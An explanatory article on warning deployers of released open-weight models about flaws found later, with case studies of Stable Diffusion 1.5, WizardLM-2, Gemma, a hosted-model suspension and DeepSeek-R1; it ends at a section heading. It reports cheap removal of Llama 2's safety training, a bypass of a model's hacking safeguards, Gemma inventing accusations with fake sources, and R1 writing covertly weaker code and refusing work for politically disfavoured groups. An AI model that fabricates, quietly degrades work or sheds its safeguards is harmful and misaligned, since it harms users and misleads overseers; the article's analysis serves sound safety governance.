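# Warning the users of a released AI model about flaws found later

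## Why released models cannot be recalled, and what a warning has to achieve

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run without help from the organisation that trained it. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and medical note-takers on such models, and researchers study how they work. The best of them tend to lag only several months behind the strongest proprietary models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If somebody finds a dangerous flaw after release, the developer can publish a corrected version and delete the old one from its own pages, but this does not change the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer often does not know who has them. It can still warn the people who run the model if it can find them.

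A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs fit the training data. The weights are stored in ordinary files, which take up about 15 gigabytes for a small language model and more than a terabyte for the largest. Anyone who has the files can copy them, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Many people call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers don't release the training data or training code. This is one reason flaws are found late, since outsiders can test how a model behaves but can seldom look up what went into it.

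### From developer to end user

A developer usually publishes a model's weights on a model hub, a website for sharing models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). One model may have several official sources. Meta's Llama models, for example, were available from Meta's own site, Hugging Face, the data-science site Kaggle and partner companies, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). A deployer is anyone who runs the model or builds it into a product. Deployers download the files to their own hardware or to rented cloud machines, or pay a hosting company to run them. The end user, such as a patient typing into a clinic's chatbot, may never learn which model is answering.

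A released model also spreads through copies and derivatives. Anyone can upload an unchanged copy, or mirror, under another name, and it stays online if the original disappears. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and then goes through further training (fine-tuning), compression to lower numerical precision (quantization) or blending with other models (merging). Distillation is a looser kind of descent, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's outputs without copying its weights. The new model can still pick up the older one's habits of behaviour, so it may have the same flaw.

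Records of which models were built from which are poor. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models and found that 29.6% named a parent. Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no parent, but a warning that relies on these records will miss some related models.

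A flawed model can spread far beyond the page where it was released. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, for instance because the file could run hidden code when loaded. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 code repositories. Flagged models also appeared in 1,239 web applications on Hugging Face, and other people had fine-tuned them into 419 further models. One small model for classifying sentiment in text, with some 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications and had been fine-tuned into 24 other models. These counts may be too high or too low. A name in a code file does not prove that anyone runs the model (the most cited one exists only for automated software tests), and the search could not cover private company code.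 Even so, Nguyen and colleagues describe a clear mismatch, since the warning is on the original model's page while the exposure is in the code, applications and other models built from it.

### What control the developer keeps

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model that users reach only through the company's servers. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which was drawing over 3 million downloads a month. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could not have reversed the release.

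| Power | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model | The developer swaps it on the server and every user gets the new version, sometimes without notice | The developer can offer a new version; each deployer decides whether to take it |
| Monitor use | Requests pass through the developer's servers | The developer sees nothing of a copy run locally |
| Switch it off | The developer can end the service or block one account | The developer can stop downloads from its own pages; existing copies keep working |
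| Identify users | Accounts and access keys | At most, the accounts that downloaded from an official page with a sign-in |

Removing a model from the big platforms still deters many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A developer can also make a bad model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer one, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Neither step removes copies already in use, as the withdrawals of Stable Diffusion 1.5, WizardLM-2 and Gemma showed.

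Companies that run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them are a middle case. Such a company has every power in the table's hosted column over its own copy, so a single warning to it could get the model corrected for all its customers at once, whereas a thousand deployers with private copies would each have to decide whether to correct their own.

### Which flaws a deployer can do something about

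A flaw here means any behaviour or property of a model that breaks a stated or implied safety, security or conduct policy, whether or not it has yet done harm. A deployer's options on learning of a flaw depend heavily on what kind it is.

Flaws that produce unsafe outputs only on certain inputs are the easiest to deal with. The deployer can block the inputs, screen the outputs or stop offering the model for the affected task. Deployers may be better placed than the developer to do this, because they know what their product is for. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the US telecommunications agency's 2024 report on open weights, gives the example of an online therapy chatbot, whose maker can add filters for harmful mental-health content that a general-purpose developer might not think of. To do this, deployers need a warning that describes the triggering inputs closely enough for them to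 write a filter.

Deployers have far fewer options when the flaw is harmful training data. If a developer discovers illegal images or instructions for weapons in the data, deployers cannot remove them from the finished weights, and Casper and colleagues report that later training has difficulty removing what a model has learned. A filter may hide the harmful outputs, but otherwise the remedy is to stop using the model.

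Sometimes the flaw is that nobody ran a particular test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harmful uses before release. A deployer that learns of such a gap can test the model for its own intended use or postpone using it, though a small firm is unlikely to manage the more expensive tests.

A released model's safeguards can be removed deliberately or weakened by accident. Deliberate removal is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. An honest deployer cannot stop strangers from doing this to their own copies. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, and Özcan and colleagues point out that standard evaluations often miss the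 loss. A deployer who knows this can test the model again after fine-tuning and put a separate filter around it.

Warnings therefore protect people only through deployers who do not want the flaw. NTIA makes the same distinction for security holes that a model brings into an application, where harm the deployer does not want is easier to prevent than harm the deployer intends. Thousands of published text models were fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Their makers will not act on a warning, and a detailed one might show them a weakness they had missed.

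### The steps from finding to fix

Suppose that a flaw affects some number of running deployments. For any one of them to end up fixed because of a warning, six things have to happen in turn:

1. Someone identifies the deployer as a person or organisation to warn.
2. The message arrives.
3. The recipient reads it and believes it.
4. The recipient recognises that it applies to the copy in use.
5. A remedy exists for that copy.
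6. The recipient applies the remedy.

Let p₁ be the share of affected deployments that pass the first step, p₂ the share of those that also pass the second, and so on. Then

share fixed = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

This equation is exact even if the steps are not independent, because each rate counts only the deployments that made it through the earlier steps. Recall authorities for cars and consumer products track the left-hand side, which they call the completion rate.

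Even if nine in ten deployments pass at each of the six steps, only about 53% (0.9⁶) are fixed. If the sender can identify only one deployer in ten and the other five rates stay at 90%, the share fixed falls to about 6%. Perfecting the other five steps would raise it only to 10%, because a product of shares cannot exceed its smallest factor. Doubling the first rate from 10% to 20% would raise it to nearly 12%. Improving either the wording of a warning or the list of addresses therefore achieves little while the other is very poor.

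The formula describes only one channel, and a second channel adds to the total only to the extent that it reaches deployments the first one missed. The formula also counts a hobbyist's laptop and a service with a million users as one deployment each, so the share of *people* protected may be much higher or lower. A sender also cannot set each rate independently. Mailing everybody who ever downloaded any version of a model would raise p₁, but most of the messages would be irrelevant to their recipients, and people who receive many irrelevant warnings stop reading them (notification fatigue), so p₃ would probably drop.

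Nobody has measured the whole chain for open-weight models, but there is evidence on several of its steps. Identification looks like the weakest step, because there is no central monitoring and most models are missing from the records of which models derive from which.

Whether deployers read and believe a warning depends partly on how developers write it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation pages, called model cards, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all the models had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields, but the safety sections often gave only general disclaimers that the model might generate harmful content, without describing what had been tested or how the model had failed. A later warning written that way would give deployers little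 reason to believe it and no specific claims to check.

Determining whether a warning applies to a given copy is partly a technical problem, and the tools for it are improving. Bin Adil and Aamir built a program that samples a model's weights and compares them with those of known base models. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates. The test was small and they ran it themselves, and the method cannot detect distillation. Even when the parent is known, somebody has to test whether the flaw survived fine-tuning.

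In ordinary software, a warning sometimes comes before the fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) counted 106 vulnerabilities in Maven, a repository of Java software packages, for which the repaired version came out only after the flaw was listed in the US national vulnerability database. Projects that used those packages had been warned but had to wait weeks to months for a fixed version. A deployer waiting for retrained weights would be in the same position, except that it might add a filter in the meantime.

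People may not use a fix even when one is available. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues traced, only four had moved to a safer file format. It is not known whether the makers of the other 20 ever saw a warning, so they may have been unaware of the problem or may have neglected to fix it.

### The case for prevention before release

Because a warning can fail in so many places, a natural response is to do more before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that developers should filter dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned. The evidence for this is fairly good. In joint work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found filtering more than ten times as effective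 against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. Developers can also widen access in stages, while they can still change their minds. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened broader access, and published the weights last.

Prevention deserves more effort than warnings, but it cannot replace them. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge but much less well for tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering also requires someone to have foreseen the danger. What staged access reveals depends on what early testers happen to look for. Withholding weights altogether has a drawback if *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is right that restrictions on their own push use towards less visible places. None of these measures affects models already in circulation.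 Tse and colleagues recognise that a developer may judge a model unacceptably dangerous only after publishing it. They write that mitigation then "must shift to ecosystem-level responses" and mention shared early-warning mechanisms, but they do not specify who would notify deployers, or how.

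## Stable Diffusion 1.5, WizardLM-2 and Gemma: models withdrawn after copies had spread

Runway withdrew the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, eight months after a researcher reported pictures of child abuse in its training data. Microsoft had withdrawn WizardLM-2 in April 2024 because its researchers had skipped a required safety test, and in 2025 Google closed one way of using Gemma after a US senator complained about the model. In each case, other people already had copies. There is no public record that any of the companies wrote to them, so deployers learned what they could from the news or from a download that stopped working.

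### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns written descriptions into pictures. Runway, a New York company, released it in October 2022, but several organisations had a part in it, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn. A research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich had worked on the earlier development, and Stability AI had supplied computing power. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a dataset that the nonprofit LAION compiled with money from Stability AI and Hugging Face. The dataset is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, so anyone who trains a model on it first has to download the pictures.

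LAION's leaders knew as early as 2021 that some of the links might lead to illegal images, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. Developers had been pointing to examples in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Hardly anyone could check, because the law forbids people to search for such material. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that an outsider who thought the dataset contained illegal material had failed to get anyone to act and then took the matter to Stanford.

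Thiel started work in about September 2023 and checked the dataset without looking at the pictures. He submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which has permission to view them. He then searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones and put those through PhotoDNA too. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), came out on 20 December 2023. He had found 3,226 suspected items of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), 1,008 of which outside organisations had validated. The real number was probably higher, since about 30% of the links he checked were already dead.

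It is less clear how much these images changed the model. Thiel thought a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children could combine the two anyway, though the abuse images probably had some influence, especially where pictures of the same victim recurred. Cleaning the dataset would help whoever trained the next model, but not people already running Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The day before the report came out, LAION told 404 Media that it was taking its datasets offline. By early January, its home page carried a notice that LAION-5B was under a safety review, as Gupta (2024) observed. Stanford had reported the links to child-protection centres in the United States and Canada so that the original pictures could be removed, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

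The advice about models got much less response. Thiel had recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible, unless somebody had added safety measures. Nine days after publication, he told Hendrix that he knew of no platform that had removed one. He guessed that there were "probably thousands" of these models, and he thought they caused most of the harm, not the dataset. Lloyd Richardson, the IT director of the Canadian centre, said of the copies on people's own computers, "We can't take that back," according to DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset*.

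The model was still popular after eight months of news coverage. In August 2024 a data scientist at the Integrity Institute counted over 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in a month, more than for any other image generator there. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads, and nobody knows how many of the people behind the rest had heard of the Stanford study. The count comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an article by AI safety experts who had asked Hugging Face why it still hosted the model. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said the company does not tolerate abuse material and encourages people to use a safer variant.

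On 29 August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. The next day it called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had written to Runway days earlier to ask why the model was still public. The timing suggests that his question prompted the removal, though Runway may have been planning it anyway. Runway's explanation was of little use to deployers, because companies run plenty of unmaintained software and one whose image tool still worked would have seen no reason to act quickly.

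Civitai, a site for sharing image models, kept hosting Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives. Its spokesperson told IEEE Spectrum that Civitai did not know what data the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. But by then the Stanford study had been public for eight months, and in April Civitai had signed up to child-safety principles, including one to limit the distribution of models used to make abuse material.

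It was also unclear who should have warned users. When version 1.5 was released, Runway's chief executive presented it as Runway's own in a Hugging Face thread called *Report : Legal issue(s)*. Stability AI, which published the later versions, told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained this one. Runway did not reply to the magazine. A warning could still have been useful, because deployers could have moved to one of the later versions, whose training data Stability AI said it had filtered. Anyone with a fine-tuned derivative would have had to repeat the fine-tuning on the new model, which is possible but takes a fair amount of work.

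LAION told holders of its dataset which product was affected and how to fix it, while Runway never gave holders of its model anything comparable. On 30 August, the day after Runway's removal, LAION announced a cleaned version without 2,236 of the suspect links. It urged everyone with the old version to switch immediately and said they could use the new version's metadata to clean existing copies, according to Data Phoenix. Removing the links safely was difficult because datasets of this kind keep a log of every change. If LAION had simply deleted them, the log would have shown offenders where to find the pictures.

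Stable Diffusion 1.5 is still easy to get. Searches of Hugging Face in July and August 2026 found unchanged copies. In November 2024, after the withdrawal, Thorn reported that models based on version 1.5 were still the most popular means of making abuse images in the dark-web communities it studies. A warning would be for the ordinary businesses and hobbyists who would rather not run such a model, and their number is hard to estimate. *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) collected data on more than 230,000 models from Civitai, but that total covers every kind of image model on the site.

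### WizardLM-2

A China-based team at Microsoft Research Asia made the language model WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The team published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took it down within hours. On 16 April it apologised on X, in a post that Android Authority reproduced. The team wrote that it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a step in the new release process, which it was now completing. According to a report that Slashdot quoted, Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, and the board tests for such things as violent or disturbing output.

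404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded the model in those few hours and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft declined to comment. The withdrawal also drew attention to the model. The hosting company OctoAI described Reddit users clamouring for a model they now presumed to be toxic.

OctoAI is the only deployer whose response is on record. It had put WizardLM-2 on its servers almost as soon as Microsoft released it, and kept it there after the withdrawal, labeled "experimental". The known problem was a missing test, so OctoAI had the testing company Vijil run the test. Within days, Vijil put 9,900 prompts to the model, including insults, threats and sexual content, and measured how often the replies were acceptable. WizardLM-2 averaged 98.33% over nine categories, against 89.46% for the Mixtral model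 it came from.

OctoAI also reported a much lower score, 92.93%, for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a popular older model, but this looks like an arithmetic error. The other two totals are plain averages of the nine category scores, and averaging Mixtral's scores the same way gives 98.49%, so WizardLM-2 did about as well as a model that businesses were already using. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2 and Vijil was selling tests, and their test may not match Microsoft's. Still, testing the model was a sensible response to hearing that its developer had skipped a test. OctoAI could do this because the WizardLM team had said which test was missing, while Runway's customers had no such information.

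Microsoft's deletion had little lasting effect on supply. LLM Reference's *WizardLM Team*, a catalogue page last reviewed in October 2026, still lists the large WizardLM-2 model for use at 65 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text).

Older WizardLM models also disappeared, although nobody had reported a fault in them. On 26 April 2024, the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) noted in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* that the team seemed to have deleted everything, and began collecting links to copies, warning that they might not be identical to the originals. By June, another user, vanillaOVO, had uploaded replicas of at least six models in *Wizard Models*. Some older models later reappeared on the WizardLM Team's own page. In the meantime, the withdrawal created a security risk, because anyone who needed one of the models had to trust a stranger's upload.

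People copy even faster when they know a removal is coming. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord, downloaded the models and moved them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found some 5,000 of them that July. A developer who wants to withdraw a dangerous model therefore has a reason not to announce the withdrawal in advance, even though honest deployers would benefit from time to prepare.

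### What a broken download tells people

Many programs fetch a model by name from the hub when they start instead of keeping their own copy, so deleting the model's page makes them fail. This alerts deployers without the developer needing a list of addresses. A deployer is unlikely to overlook a product that has stopped working, and the alert reaches only those who use the model.

Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 disrupted only some of the users who already had copies. Afterwards Nair, a Hugging Face engineer, posted advice for users of Diffusers, the company's software for running image generators. Diffusers could load a model from a file on the user's own disk, but it looked up the matching settings on Runway's page. Users who had already saved that page's contents noticed nothing, but others got an error even though they had the weights. Some of those who got the error were probably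 running derivatives, because Diffusers looked up the settings for those on the same page. A company that runs a model in a serious product is likely to have stored everything locally, since it will not want its service to depend on someone else's web page.

The bigger weakness is that an error message doesn't explain why a model is missing. In the Hugging Face forum thread *License Agreement Error*, a user called aki0327 took the missing page for a licensing problem and asked the forum to reset their access. Another user replied that Runway's page no longer existed and recommended a copy with the same content. A third explained that the error could mean that the model was deleted or private, or that the user had mistyped its name, but nobody in the thread mentioned child abuse images.

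Nair likewise explained how to get the software working again and said nothing about safety. In *Change model repo id*, Hugging Face staff member hysts repaired a demonstration program by pointing it to an identical copy of the model. muhammad-mujtaba-ai told other users in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down* only that the model was gone and that they should use another.

These were reasonable responses from people who thought they had a technical fault. The easiest way to fix a missing model is to find a copy elsewhere, which gets the program working again with the flaw intact. The breakage made people act quickly, but without an explanation, they undid the withdrawal. This evidence is only a handful of posts, and other deployers may have read the news and switched to a newer model without writing about it. But two of the people involved worked for the hub that had hosted the model,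 and if they did not pass on the reason, an ordinary user probably would not have learned it there.

### Gemma

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google. Until the end of October 2025, people could also try it without downloading it, in AI Studio, a Google website for developers. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about news articles Gemma had invented that tied her and the activist Robby Starbuck to false child-abuse allegations. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the senator's office, gives this background.

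Gemma also made up an accusation when asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, setting it in a 1987 election campaign and adding links to supposed news stories. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, Blackburn wrote that there had never been such an accusation, that the campaign was in 1998 and that the links led to error pages or unrelated articles, as Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported. She published the letter on Friday, 31 October. Google announced late that day that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, according to Whitwam's *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (2025).

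Google said it removed Gemma from AI Studio because it had seen reports of non-developers asking the model factual questions there, a use it had never intended. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API. Google later replied to Blackburn, but the reply is public only through her account. According to her, Google argued that all large language models sometimes make things up, and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to deal with the risk.

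Blackburn (2025) rejected both points in a second letter on 19 November. She wrote that developers had already built Gemma's weights into hundreds of applications, which closing AI Studio did not affect. Google's main hosted model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and she took this as evidence that Google knew how to prevent it. She also saw a pattern of bias against conservatives, and demanded that Google shut its models down until it could control them.

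She was right about the applications. Google had closed the one access point where it could see people misusing Gemma, which may well have spared casual users some false answers but left every downloaded copy unchanged. Her comparison with Gemini is weaker, because a better answer to one question from another Google model does not show that the same safeguards would fit into a model that runs on a laptop, or would stay there once a stranger had the weights. The letters give examples of false claims about conservatives but do not support the charge of bias with a comparison to what Gemma produces about other politicians. Google could meet her demand for a shutdown only for models on its own servers.

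Blackburn's second letter also misreads a download count when it describes Gemma as "downloaded by more than 200 million people". *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, by two Google employees (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025), had announced in August 2025 that downloads of the whole Gemma family had passed 200 million. One developer may download several sizes and versions, and an automated system may download the same model every time it starts, so the number of people who downloaded Gemma must be much smaller. The number of people who use it could be smaller or larger, because a single download can serve everyone who opens an app.

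Downloads of Gemma have since passed a billion, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026). That total excludes the copies built into Android and Chrome, as The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* noted. Developers have also published more than 100,000 variants of Gemma. The number of variants is probably more useful than the number of downloads for planning a warning, because each variant has a publisher who might be reachable.

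A notice that Gemma sometimes invents facts would have been close to useless. Every deployer of a language model should already know this, and the general disclaimers that Chae and colleagues found in model documentation cover it. Deployers also could not have acted on the notice, because no filter can recognise false statements in general. A separate notice for every invented fact would cause notification fatigue.

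A narrower notice could have been worth sending. Suppose Google had tested how often each version of Gemma makes up an accusation with fake sources when asked whether a named person has committed a crime. If the rate was high, a homework app could refuse questions about crimes by real people. A search tool could let the model answer only from documents it had retrieved, and check that every link works before showing it. A company that uses Gemma to sort invoices could ignore the notice. The notice would have to describe the type of question, because blocking Blackburn's name alone would protect only her.

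Google has not published such a rate, so it is hard to tell whether the failure Blackburn ran into was rare or regular. A general weakness is worth a notice when someone can say which inputs trigger it and how often, and the answer is worse than deployers would expect. The closest Google came to this was its statement that it never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. That would have been a usable restriction if Google had addressed it to the makers of apps built on Gemma, but Google gave it as a reason for closing a website that those apps did not depend on.

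### How fast a hosted model can go offline

Google took only hours to remove Gemma from AI Studio because it hosted the model there. A larger example followed in June 2026, after Anthropic released two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

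CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic said it could not reliably sort its users by nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Even a company with an account for every customer may not know which customers an order covers.

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and the request at 9:59 failed, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Other accounts may have lost access a little earlier or later than the one he tested. By comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for 253 days after the Stanford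 report.

A quick withdrawal can still be unjustified. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. It replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company therefore objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." If Anthropic was right, those people lost a product for very little gain in safety. Deployers of an open-weight model can at least judge a warning for themselves before deciding whether to stop using the model.

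Anthropic's customers did get an explanation. Willison's failed request returned error 404 ("not found"), with a message that contained the name of the missing model, an instruction to switch to another model, Opus 4.8, and a link to Anthropic's statement. Every program that tried to use Fable 5 received this message automatically, at the moment its owner needed to act. People who looked for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Runway's old page also got error 404, but with no reason or suggested replacement, and had to ask strangers on a forum what it meant.

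## DeepSeek-R1: a flaw found by outsiders ten months after release

Outsiders measured how often DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, fails and on which inputs, whereas Google never published how often Gemma invents accusations. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that R1 writes insecure code more often when its instructions mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The flaw raises the share of bad answers, so nobody can see it in a single answer, and there is no faulty line of code for a patch to replace.

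### The experiment

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. Before each task, they gave the model a one-sentence system prompt, which is an instruction that a deployer places before a user's request. The plain version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added who the code was for, where the customer was, or both, for example a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. The researchers ran each of the 121 system prompts five times with each of the 50 tasks, so every model in the study received 30,250 prompts.

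The team ran the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, directly from its weights so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. With the plain prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained severe vulnerabilities (mistakes an attacker could exploit). A Western open model scored 16%, according to the security and law site Lawfare, so R1's coding was respectable for its time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system (software that runs machinery such as pumps) based in Tibet, R1's share of vulnerable answers rose to 27.2%.

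In 1,000 such tasks, the number of vulnerable answers would rise from about 190 to about 272. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after writing out a full plan for the code in its reasoning. A deployer would notice a refusal at once, but the insecure answers look like normal ones. In one example, R1 wrote payment code for a financial institution in Tibet with secret values typed directly into it, and described the code as following PayPal's best practices.

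A follow-up experiment had R1 build a whole website for a Uyghur community group. The site had a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and see the users' data. The researchers repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 scrambled the stored passwords insecurely or not at all. A site R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws. The researchers did not publish the number of repeats or a comparable rate for the fan club's site, so the result is mainly illustrative.

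### How far to trust the figures

Nobody could grade 30,250 answers per model by hand, so CrowdStrike had another language model score each answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this automated judge, a person scored 85 randomly chosen answers. The two agreed on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of cases, or about 77 of the 85. The judge's F1 score was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's alarms that were right, with recall, the share of vulnerable answers it caught:

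F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A finding of 8 percentage points can hold even if the judge has an error rate of 9%. Suppose the judge misses one vulnerable answer in ten and wrongly flags one secure answer in ten, whatever the prompt. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, the measured rates would be 26% and 34%. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 8, so such errors tend to understate a real effect. They would create a false one only if they depended on the wording, for instance if the judge was more likely to flag code that contained the word "Uyghur". The check on 85 answers cannot rule this out, because it covered fewer than one answer per wording.

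The number of comparisons is a bigger problem. Each wording received 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 for the plain prompt. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, according to a simple significance test. But with 120 altered wordings to compare with the plain one, about six should pass the usual 5% threshold even if wording makes no difference. CrowdStrike calls several differences statistically significant but does not name the test it used or report any correction for the number of comparisons.

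The Tibet figure also looks smaller against a closer comparison. The Washington Post had reported some of the results in September, and Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the Post's figure of 22.8% for industrial control systems when the request named no such customer. If that figure and the Tibet figure come from the same set of runs, the industrial setting accounts for nearly half of the rise from 19%. Tibet added the other 4.4 points, or 11 answers out of 250, and chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in four. The Post's most dramatic figure was 42.1%, for control systems run by the Islamic State. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so this percentage may rest on fewer than 100 answers.

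The broader claim, that politically sensitive names make R1's code worse, has better support. The list of wordings suggests that the team combined each place or group with 12 settings, which would give some 3,000 prompts per name. With that many prompts, even a difference of two or three points would stand out from chance. The names that CrowdStrike singles out are also ones that the Chinese government objects to. If the differences were due to chance, retailers and car makers would have been among them too. The effect is therefore likely to be real, but its size in any particular setting is uncertain.

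CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from alarming findings about AI, but it was fairly careful. It published the list of wordings, warned that the trigger words do not make every answer worse, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It favored the explanation that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line had led the model to associate certain names with bad things, and that this also affected its code. CrowdStrike did not publish the 50 tasks or the rate for each wording, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

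### Why deployers were unlikely to notice

A company that builds software for a Tibetan client sees only the answers to its own prompts, and has none written for a client elsewhere to compare them with. Nearly three-quarters of its answers have no severe flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rate of severe flaws from 19% to 27.2%, it would need to review about 410 answers to each of two prompts for security flaws, compared with the 250 per wording in the study.

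Insecure AI-written code is also so common that a programmer who finds a security flaw in it will probably blame AI in general rather than suspect the particular model. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that code from more than 100 models passed the security firm Veracode's checks only 56% of the time. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a harder test of four leading hosted models. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. Security vendors paid for both tests. The percentages are not comparable with R1's because CrowdStrike used different tasks.

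A warning addressed only to users of the full R1 would miss some of the people affected. DeepSeek also released smaller models distilled from R1. CrowdStrike tested one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and found the same pattern, often in a stronger form. Comparing weights would not link this model to R1, because it is built on a Llama model. Models fine-tuned from it may also have the flaw, though nobody has tested how much of it survives fine-tuning.

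### How the finding reached people

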